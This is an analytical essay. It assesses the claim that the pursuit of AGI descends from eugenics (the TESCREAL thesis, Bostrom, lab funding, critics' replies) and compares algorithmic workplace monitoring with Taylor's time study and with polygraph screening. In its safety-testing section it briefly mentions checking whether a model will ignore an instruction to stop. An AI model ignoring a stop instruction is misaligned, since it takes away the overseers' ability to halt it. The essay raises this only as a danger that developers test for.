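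Medical diagnosis from faces is different when doctors know how a condition affects the face and can confirm the diagnosis in another way. Fetal alcohol syndrome, for example, can alter facial features, and a doctor can also ask about drinking during pregnancy. "Sublime" criticizes diagnostic software for reasoning backwards, from symptoms to disease, without understanding that the disease causes the symptoms. But doctors also start from symptoms, and they can test what the software suggests. When no such check exists, diagnosing a personality disorder from a photograph is physiognomy, even if it is described in medical terms.

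The studies of criminals, dating profiles and business graduates are not evidence against using a language model to draft a letter or explain a theorem, because those tasks don't involve judging faces. But many chatbots now accept pictures, and a manager who uploads an applicant's photograph and asks how conscientious the applicant looks is using the chatbot as physiognomic AI, whatever its developers intended.

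## Is the pursuit of AGI a continuation of eugenics?

The best-known claim that AI descends from eugenics is about what people want from AGI, and it doesn't depend on software that judges faces. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres made it in an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that the ideals behind the AGI project come from Anglo-American eugenics through seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

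- Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist group in 1988 and favoured free markets and unlimited growth.
- Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far surpasses human beings.
- Cosmists, in the modern version led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want humanity's descendants, including AIs, to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
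- Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good.
- Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

### The argument

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper section by section. Its argument has five steps.

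1. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton onwards, tried to change the population over many generations by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other technologies seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within one generation.
2. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which then became part of the second wave. The other six movements share many of its members and its hope of a technological paradise.
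3. The prejudices of the first wave, including racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread in these movements.
4. People from the movements founded and funded the leading AGI laboratories, and their beliefs drive the race to build AGI.
5. Nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, and the attempt to build one already harms people. Researchers should therefore build systems with well-defined tasks.

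The paper doesn't accuse everyone who works on AGI of holding these beliefs. But Gebru thinks the historical connection is close. She said at an online event that she had expected a subtle link and found "a direct link to eugenics", according to the transcript, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

### From Julian Huxley to "transhuman AGI"

The first link, between eugenics and transhumanism, is well documented and depends largely on the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, Huxley wrote that by controlling heredity the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His presidency connects the two movements only through one person,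 but the essay connects their ideas, because it extends the eugenicists' aim of improving the species.

It doesn't show which of Huxley's opinions later transhumanists adopted. He had also co-written a 1935 book that attacked Nazi theories of race. The World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998, condemned the coercion in earlier eugenic programmes and rejected their assumptions about race and class.

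Torres replies that transhumanism is still "liberal eugenics", and that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. This could happen if, for example, employers rejected people whose parents had not enhanced them. But this prediction needs more evidence than Huxley's career. The sterilisation laws were so harmful because officials could override a person's refusal, and transhumanists who want enhancement to be voluntary have not inherited that feature of eugenics.

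The best evidence of a link between transhumanism and AGI is the purpose stated by Goertzel, who helped to name AGI. He co-edited the first book on the subject in 2007, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term to him. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Goertzel wanted to build AGI to create "post-humans", and that the book called this "transhuman AGI".

But the goal is older than the name. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the pursuit of human-level AI back at least to the 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, two years before Huxley's essay and 33 years before the Extropians organised. Transhumanists may have revived the goal and given it a new purpose, but they did not invent it. The philosopher Seth Lazar has made a similar criticism, calling the TESCREAL account highly polemical and saying that it ignores other strands in the history of AI.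 Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", but this doesn't address the omission. Gebru gives a better answer when she says that other writers have found eugenic influences on the field's founders, including John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal. That would be a separate link to eugenics, and it would need its own evidence.

### Racist statements and the ranking of intelligence

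Torres's evidence of prejudice begins with an email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student. In it, he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Bostrom later taught at Oxford and became one of the founders of longtermism. In January 2023, after he heard that someone was searching the list's archives, he published an apology.

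In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom calls his 1996 email disgusting and says it never represented his views. He writes that he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements. He left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, which Torres took as a refusal to withdraw the original claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Oxford investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. The student newspaper Cherwell observed that the email doesn't appear to mention eugenics.

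Torres accepts that a single statement like the 1996 email shouldn't define a career, and in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* treats the email as background to Bostrom's later work. That work is better evidence, because Bostrom published its ideas for others to use. In a 2002 paper that helped launch longtermism, he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity, meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children than others. Ronald Fisher had the same worry and proposed family allowances to change who had children, whereas Bostrom thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before natural selection had much effect.

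Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg returned to the subject in a 2017 book chapter and wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. Torres checked the three papers they cited, all from the 1970s and 1980s. One argued that earlier studies had missed the effect partly because they left out "nonwhites", who had more children and lower test scores. The eugenicists would have recognised that argument, although citing a paper doesn't necessarily mean endorsing everything in it.

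Some of the evidence concerns how much these communities value intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that would have subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. This resembles the eugenicists' ranking of people more closely than the email does, since it counts average intelligence against a person. Torres also cites a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists, defended allowing the killing of some disabled newborns. That argument bears on which lives people think are worth living, but Singer wasn't writing about AGI, so the book is weak evidence of why anyone wants to build it.

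Gebru and Torres call such attitudes "pervasive" among members, but a collection of bad examples cannot establish how common they are. Torres told the Truthdig audience that instances "pop up everywhere" once one starts looking. Such instances might also turn up in other groups of similar size that have left decades of messages online. A survey comparing AGI researchers with other computer scientists would be better evidence.

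### Who paid for the laboratories

People connected with the seven movements were important early backers of AGI companies. According to Globaia, DeepMind's first investors included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, and DeepMind's founders secured Thiel's money after a conference about the singularity. Open Philanthropy, which funds effective altruist causes, gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

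This is good evidence that the movements helped start the race, but weaker evidence that their beliefs drive it now. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) reports that when Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch was that the industry was close to creating AGI. People can buy such shares for profit without wanting to become posthuman, and those investors would still want AGI if every transhumanist in the industry changed their mind.

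Some of the links are also weak. Globaia's funding list includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director advises xAI.

Several AI investors have also backed companies that screen or edit embryos. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband had invested in Preventive, a start-up with $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited disease. Thiel's Founders Fund has invested in Nucleus Genomics, which in June 2025 began offering software that lets parents compare embryos from fertility treatment by predicted traits, including IQ. Longtermists were already familiar with the idea of selecting embryos for IQ. Bostrom published a paper in 2014 estimating that ten successive rounds of selection could raise IQ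 by up to 130 points.

These investments show that the technologies of second-wave eugenics appeal to some of the same people as AGI. Because the investments are recent, they are better evidence of those people's values than a message from 1996. But they don't show that anyone is building AGI for the same purpose. Altman has also invested in nuclear fusion, and that doesn't make fusion eugenic. The two companies also differ. Preventing a disease doesn't require believing that intelligent people are worth more, while a product that ranks embryos by IQ encourages parents to act on that belief. The parents still make the choice, so the old dispute about whether free choice can be eugenics applies fully to Nucleus, though it hardly applies to a chatbot.

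### Brennan's reply

The most detailed reply is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label usefully describes assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree about little but share assumptions a medieval peasant would notice, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan also accepts that many people find the future the two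 men envision unappealing, and that more of them should have a say in it.

But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI while rejecting transhumanism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

Torres also argues that the movements are dangerous because their members take extreme thought experiments seriously. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that torturing one person is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that philosophers of every kind use repugnant cases to test their principles, and that longtermists usually refuse to follow such arguments to their conclusions. The activities Torres documents are mostly those of any social movement, such as raising money and advising governments.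 Bankman-Fried's fraud was an exception, and Brennan says effective altruists universally condemned it. But their condemnation doesn't settle whether the movement's ideas encouraged him to take such risks, so Brennan dismisses this example too quickly.

Brennan argues that caring about future people is common sense, since most victims of climate change have not been born yet, and that the real disagreement is about facts. On this view, people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't expect this worry about the climate, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is too strong, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much a risk matters. Suppose two people agree that a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The expected loss is 8 million lives for the one who counts only the 8 billion people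 now alive, and about a billion for the one who also counts a trillion future people. In Brennan's own example, someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction from climate change should consider banning aeroplanes only if they are a longtermist.

Brennan finally criticises Torres's own proposals, which are to slow or halt technological innovation and end economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children survived to age 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and that premature babies and many disabled people need technology to stay alive. This is a serious objection to those proposals, but it doesn't apply to the paper Torres wrote with Gebru, in which they ask researchers to build different systems rather than stop building.

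The published reply does not discuss eugenics. Brennan wrote a passage about it but cut it and posted it on a blog. The reply weakens the claim that the seven movements form one dangerous ideology, but it does not affect the evidence about Huxley and Bostrom's writings.

### People who disagree, and definitions that do too

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. They argue that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles and overlooks the left-wing supporters each has had. They were still making this argument in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres describe public friendships, donations and publications, and someone like Bostrom does belong to several of the movements. The objection about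 incompatible principles is better, and it means that a critic can't attribute one member's opinion to the rest.

Torres has since explained in an FAQ that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare are not "TESCREALists". This makes the claim fairer and narrower, so evidence about effective altruism in general, such as Singer's book, counts for less.

The argument also has to cover people who want to stop AGI. Torres answers that they share a vision of the future with the people who want to build it, and that the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, RNS (2026), a news service that covers religion, reported Torres's opinion that the dispute between the camps is essentially a family quarrel. Torres may be right about their distant hopes, but this view is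 a poor guide to policy, since one camp would welcome a law against building AGI and the other would fight it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that Gebru and Torres, among other critics, risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is. Some definitions of human-level AI require a body, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Goertzel's "transhuman AGI" may express a eugenic ideal, but it is hard to see one in Wozniak's test.

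Each definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities matter. OpenAI's, for example, refers to "economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Not all of these definitions can be traced to Galton, but a critic can still say what is wrong with a particular one by naming the judgement it makes.

On the evidence, eugenics influenced transhumanism, and transhumanists influenced the AGI laboratories. This supports the claim that the pursuit of AGI descends partly from eugenics. Calling it a continuation would also require showing that the people building AGI share the eugenicists' aim or repeat their harm. This has been shown for some individuals' ideas, but not for the project as a whole.

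### Worthy and unworthy minds

In *Disabling Intelligences*, Rua Williams relies less on personal connections and argues that people who build and buy AI share the eugenicists' habit of measuring a person's worth by ability. In Quinn's account, this happens partly through work. People want to automate housework, for instance, because they look down on the women and people of colour who have usually done it, and automating it lowers its status further.

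Williams also describes a "Disability Diversion", in which developers justify a product by saying it will help disabled people, although disabled people had no part in designing it and it doesn't meet their needs. This is the most useful idea in the argument because anyone can check it by asking a company which disabled people it consulted, what they asked for and whether they use the product. A product that passes this check is a counterexample, and Williams doesn't reject technology itself.

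"Metaeugenics" is harder to test. Williams uses the word for the cultural norms and demands that push "deviant bodies into conformity", including the standards people apply to themselves. That definition is so broad that it might cover a school's dress code or a person's own wish to be cleverer. Such norms can hurt people badly, but the eugenics laws gave officials power over a person's body, and the word "metaeugenics" makes that difference easy to miss. Williams partly accepts this shift of subject, writing that the problem is not AI's eugenics but "our eugenics problem". If so, the problem could remain even if a society stopped using AI.

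The comparison is strongest where someone uses AI to decide who gets something. Williams discusses insurers whose systems harm disabled people, and such an insurer can deny someone treatment because of a low estimate of their worth. The comparison is weaker for chatbots that help people write. Williams objects that these encourage conformity, which may be true, but making people's prose more alike is a different harm from excluding them.

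Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) has brought the connection between AI and eugenics to a wider audience. Any such history can trace how methods passed from Galton's statistics to machine learning, or how aims passed from Huxley to people who hope for posthumans, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### The argument about safety testing

Gebru and Torres's objection to undefined systems does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers who test a bridge know what loads it has to carry, but nobody can write a similar specification for a system that is supposed to do any task. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about subjects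 including crushed glass and antisemitism.

A little statistics makes the objection more exact. If a system fails at a proportion *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, but only if they drew the test tasks at random from the tasks that users will bring. Testers can do that for software that translates hospital leaflets, by collecting leaflets. Nobody knows the full range of tasks for a system meant for everything, so even a million successful tests would not justify the same confidence.

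Developers can reply that they test for particular dangers, such as whether a model will ignore an instruction to stop or help someone make a weapon. These tests are worth doing, but they cover only the dangers someone has thought of. A company can also build a narrow product on a general model and test the product. The argument therefore justifies caution about releasing general systems for unrestricted use, but it doesn't prove that every use of them is unsafe.

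*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar recommendation without relying on the history of eugenics. It advises researchers to choose specific goals, pursue several different ones and involve more people in choosing them.

But the recommendation doesn't address what was wrong with eugenics. A program that labels people criminals from their photographs has a well-defined task, as did the officials who classified people as feeble-minded. A rule that allowed only systems with narrow purposes would permit such programs but restrict a chatbot that ranks nobody.

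Gebru and Torres's evidence about present harms also does not support the claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters, and some said the work left them mentally scarred. This is a strong complaint about how OpenAI got its data, but industries with no connection to eugenics also pay poor workers badly for harmful work.

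### What AI's present abilities change

Some critics also treat AGI as an empty promise. Maréchal calls the claim that it is imminent "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype". In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. If the promise were empty, AGI would, like eugenics, be a false science that powerful people believed.

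That version of the comparison no longer works. In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof doesn't make the model sentient or all-knowing, as Maréchal says promoters expect AGI to be. But companies that build general-purpose models are plainly producing something real, whatever they believe about the future. The proof is also a reason to doubt Gebru and Torres's recommendation, because a ban on general systems would mean giving up results like this one.

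Arguments about values and power can hold even if AI is useful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, argues that the goal of the AGI race is a machine that its builders control. Both concerns become more serious as the machines improve, since control over a system that didn't work would be worth little. Williams's concern about worth also becomes more serious. If machines come to do most economically valuable work, a government that values people only for that work will have less reason to look after anyone.

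## Time study, lie detectors and algorithmic management

Critics who compare AI to workplace surveillance can draw on two well-documented historical cases. Around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor had workers timed with a stopwatch to find out how fast they could do their jobs. Later in the twentieth century, American companies used the polygraph, or lie detector, to judge whether people were honest, until Congress stopped most of them in 1988. Employers now use software for both purposes.

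### Taylor's stopwatch

Taylor wanted managers to study every job, work out the best way to do it and give workers exact instructions. He called this scientific management, and his most famous example came from Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania. *The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1913; first published in 1911) describes a gang of about 75 men who carried "pigs" of iron, weighing about 92 pounds each, up a plank into a railway car. Each man loaded about 12.5 tons a day and earned $1.15.

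Taylor decided that a good man could load 47.5 tons. He picked a labourer whom he called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day to follow orders. According to *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a man with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to walk and when to rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded the full amount.

American Heritage gives the old rate as 304 pigs in a ten-hour day, or one every two minutes. The new rate works out to about 1,160 pigs, or one every 31 seconds. Schmidt did 3.8 times as much work for 1.6 times the pay, so the company's wage cost fell from 9.2 cents a ton to 3.9 cents.

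Historians doubt much of this story. In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) relied almost entirely on primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was wrong. Taylor's associate Morris Cooke assembled much of the book from Taylor's talks. A *Letter to the Editor* of the *Journal of Management History* complains that he embellished them like "a reporter adding color to a dull story". The two men who ran the trial left a report dated June 1899. They had timed selected men loading at top speed for a few minutes, then subtracted 40 per cent for rest and delays.

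The story is therefore poor evidence that Taylor had found the right pace scientifically. But a comparison with AI doesn't depend on the story, because many employers did adopt such methods. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes how they spread to offices. In the early 1900s, firms attached counters to typewriters to record keystrokes, and some posted charts of each clerk's output to make clerks compete.

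Army officers had introduced parts of Taylor's system in some government workshops without much resistance, according to the Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020). But in August 1911 the moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out after a man timed one of them with a stopwatch, a practice they called humiliating. A committee of the House of Representatives questioned Taylor, and in 1915 Congress barred the army from paying any manager who timed a worker's job with a stopwatch. The ban covered all the arsenals and lasted more than 30 years, but it did not apply to private employers.

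The moulders' complaint shows that time study could harm workers in two ways. Managers could use the record to demand a faster pace, and skilled men felt degraded by being timed, whatever happened to their pay.

### Testing workers for honesty

A polygraph records bodily reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from changes in these reactions whether the person is lying. In the mid-1980s American examiners gave about 2 million tests a year, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that employers accounted for about 98 per cent of them. Some tests included questions about religion, sex, politics or union membership. The office found no evidence that the tests were valid for screening workers or that they reduced theft.

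Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites an estimate from Senate testimony that 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing a test. That would be about one test in five. The figure can only be rough, since nobody knew for certain who had lied.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refused one. It made exceptions for some security and drug companies and for investigations of a specific loss. Congress also exempted government agencies. By 2002, according to Mother Jones, 62 per cent of police departments tested applicants, up from 19 per cent in 1964.

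The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why polygraph screening fails even when the test is fairly accurate. In its example, an agency tests 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. The council thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this. The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

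| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

On the sensitive setting, the test wrongly fails only 16 per cent of loyal employees. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so about 200 loyal people fail for each spy whom the test catches. The strict setting spares most of them and misses eight of the ten spies. In general, if a fraction *b* of the people tested are guilty, and the test fails a fraction *s* of the guilty and *f* of the innocent, the share of those failing who are guilty is

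*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Thieves are more common in shops than spies are in governments, so an employer might expect a smaller share of the people who fail the test to be innocent. Suppose that 1 worker in 10 steals and the test performs as it does on the sensitive setting. Among 10,000 workers, 800 thieves and 1,440 honest people would fail, so almost two-thirds of them would still be innocent. More than 1 worker in 6 would have to be a thief before a failed test was more likely to be right than wrong.

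Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up. It also warned that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react in ways that look like lying.

The council did think that polygraph screening might deter misconduct and prompt confessions, because people believe the machine works. An employer can therefore benefit from a polygraph even if it doesn't detect lies, which helps explain why companies kept using it.

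### How common algorithmic management is

In a survey published in 2025, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to punishing poor work. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm that only schedules shifts by computer counts as a user, and the software need not involve AI. More intrusive tools are less common outside the United States. Fifty-five per cent of American firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory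 committee to the OECD. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms used software to reward good performance and 14 per cent used it to punish poor performance.

Workers report much less algorithmic management than managers do. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17 per cent of European workers said a computer program monitored their performance at least to some extent, and 16 per cent said one allocated their tasks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 EU workers in 2024 and 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, 37 per cent said their employer tracked their hours, and algorithmic management affected about a quarter. The managers' figures are higher because a firm counts if it uses a single tool anywhere, though some workers may also be unaware of the software.

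Monitoring is most intense in online platform work, where people do professional jobs remotely for many clients. In a survey described in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking, and half said the platform watched their screens.

The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw much of this in 1987. It estimated that American employers were already using computer statistics to evaluate 4 to 6 million office workers, mostly clerks with repetitive jobs, and expected monitoring to reach people at every level as email spread. It noted that US law did not require monitoring to be fair. But the evidence on stress was thin, partly because the computers that timed telephone operators' calls also sent them the next call as soon as the line was free, so researchers studying the operators couldn't tell which caused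 the stress. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* criticises the agency for recommending that Congress wait and see.

### What monitoring does to workers

The evidence is now much better. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples containing 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.23). Its correlation with overall performance was 0.05, not distinguishable from zero, and its correlation with performance of the main task alone was 0.11.

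To see how large these effects are, suppose that an employer monitors half of its staff and that scores in each half follow a bell curve. The chance that a random monitored worker scores higher than a random unmonitored one is then

Φ(√2 *r* / √(1 − *r*²)),

where *r* is the correlation and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If monitoring made no difference, the chance would be 50 per cent. It is 61 per cent for stress and 53 per cent for overall performance.

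Ravid and colleagues also separated the studies by the purpose that employers gave.

| Stated purpose | Correlation with performance | Correlation with stress |
|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Safety or administration | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Only monitoring for safety or administration had a clear link to better performance, and monitoring without a stated purpose had none. Stress was higher in every group, but the estimated increase for safety and administration comes from only four samples and could be zero. The team later expanded the analysis to 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

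*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. It also had a small positive correlation (0.09) with counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources, which employers hope to prevent. Workers may be retaliating against monitoring as a sign of distrust.

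Many of these studies were short laboratory experiments. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is a poor model of a job where people may work for years under a supervisor who can dismiss them. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably understate the effects in real workplaces.

Some newer evidence supports monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it aimed to develop staff or prevent misconduct. But this is one fairly small sample, and without an experiment it is hard to rule out that better-run firms monitor more.

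The type of monitoring also matters. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the Joint Research Centre's survey to compare ten kinds of digital oversight. Workers tracked physically, through cameras, wearable sensors or GPS, had less autonomy and more intense work, even without algorithmic management. Monitoring of computer activity had slightly negative or neutral links with job quality. Jobs with physical tracking may have had worse conditions to begin with, so the survey cannot prove that the tracking caused them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a keystroke logger harms office workers as much as a wristband harms warehouse workers.

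### Why the comparison is close to identity

The OECD divides algorithmic management into tools that instruct, monitor and evaluate workers. In Taylor's story, the man with the watch told Schmidt when to walk, timed him and made sure he met the target on which his pay depended. A warehouse system does the same three things when it assigns each item, records how long a worker takes and compares the result with a target. The 15 uses the OECD lists include a performance leaderboard, which is a digital version of the chart of clerks' output.

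Employers still choose the system, keep the record and want more work from people who depend on them for wages. From 2013, Tesco made warehouse workers in Britain and Ireland wear armbands that recorded their movements and unscheduled breaks, and used the results in promotion decisions, according to Duke Magazine's *The extent of employee surveillance is greater than you know*. The workers objected, but most could not easily leave. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouses, cites research that finds algorithmic monitoring especially effective on people who have few other job options.

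It is correct to call these systems workplace surveillance. The harm the Watertown moulders complained of came from being timed and from who was timing them, so replacing the stopwatch with a sensor wouldn't have satisfied them.

The claim doesn't cover everything in the OECD's definition. Software that allocates shifts may cause hardship, but it needn't record how anyone works. For some tools, the lie detector is a better comparison than the stopwatch. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished between monitoring the work, for example by counting keystrokes, and testing the worker, for example by looking for signs of dishonesty or drug use. It acknowledged that the two overlap, because a record of keystrokes also shows when someone takes a break. Software that rates the tone of a worker's calls is closer to the lie detector, because its rating is a guess about a state of mind.

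### What software adds

The sociologist Gary Marx notes in *Measuring Everything That Moves* that managers used to depend on their senses, their memory and records that workers often filled in themselves. Software that records everyone all day removes the relief workers had while a supervisor was timing someone else.

Constant checking also multiplies mistakes. Suppose that a program wrongly flags an honest worker for misconduct on only 1 working day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that this worker gets at least one false flag in a year of 250 working days is

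1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

In practice the errors may repeatedly affect the same people, such as a worker whose disability makes them move differently. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but each of them would be flagged more often.

The council's calculation about spies applies to any software that searches a large workforce for rare misconduct, though it can also matter whether a flag can be checked. An investigator can check a report that someone copied a confidential file, and find out why, but has no better test for a report that someone sounds disloyal, just as the polygraph examiner had none. Devices that infer attention from brain signals have the same problem.

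Software can also act automatically on its assessments of workers. In a 2018 letter about a warehouse in Baltimore, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon has said that managers can override it. Schmidt knew whom to argue with, however harsh his overseer may have been. In the OECD's survey, managers' most common concern, raised by 28 per cent, was unclear accountability when the software made a wrong decision.

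Experiments have had mixed results on whether people mind a computer boss more than a human one. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes one in which people doing short tasks online had either an AI manager or a human one. The two groups reported no significant differences in motivation or fairness, although people in a survey for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers. *The algorithmic management paradox* cites experiments in which surveillance by an algorithm reduced people's sense of autonomy more than equivalent surveillance by a person, especially when its purpose was to judge them. People doing a brief online task have little to lose, so the first result is weak evidence of how people react to software that can end their employment.

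### Safety, fairness and bad bosses

Employers can make a serious case that human supervisors are sometimes worse. Overseers in early factories were often despotic, and a manager without records can promote friends and punish people for personal reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment found workplaces where staff accepted electronic monitoring because it made supervisors judge them by fair criteria. In the OECD's survey, 60 per cent of managers thought the software had improved their decisions. However, they were assessing their own decisions, and they disagreed about bias. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced it, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

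A consistent rule is fairer than a supervisor's whim only if the rule is reasonable and workers can challenge mistakes. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, separates the intensity of algorithmic control from its clarity. Intensity is how closely the system watches and restricts workers, and clarity is how well they can understand, predict and appeal against it. An employer can improve clarity without reducing intensity. For example, a warehouse worker may know exactly how the software calculates the target and still find it too high.

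The safety argument is stronger for some tools. A location sensor can help rescuers find an employee after an accident, and *Fulfillment of the Work Games* mentions research in which some women gig workers felt safer because the platform tracked them. But an employer can also use a sensor installed for safety to time breaks. If safety is the real purpose, the employer loses nothing by making a promise that workers can enforce not to use the data for discipline.

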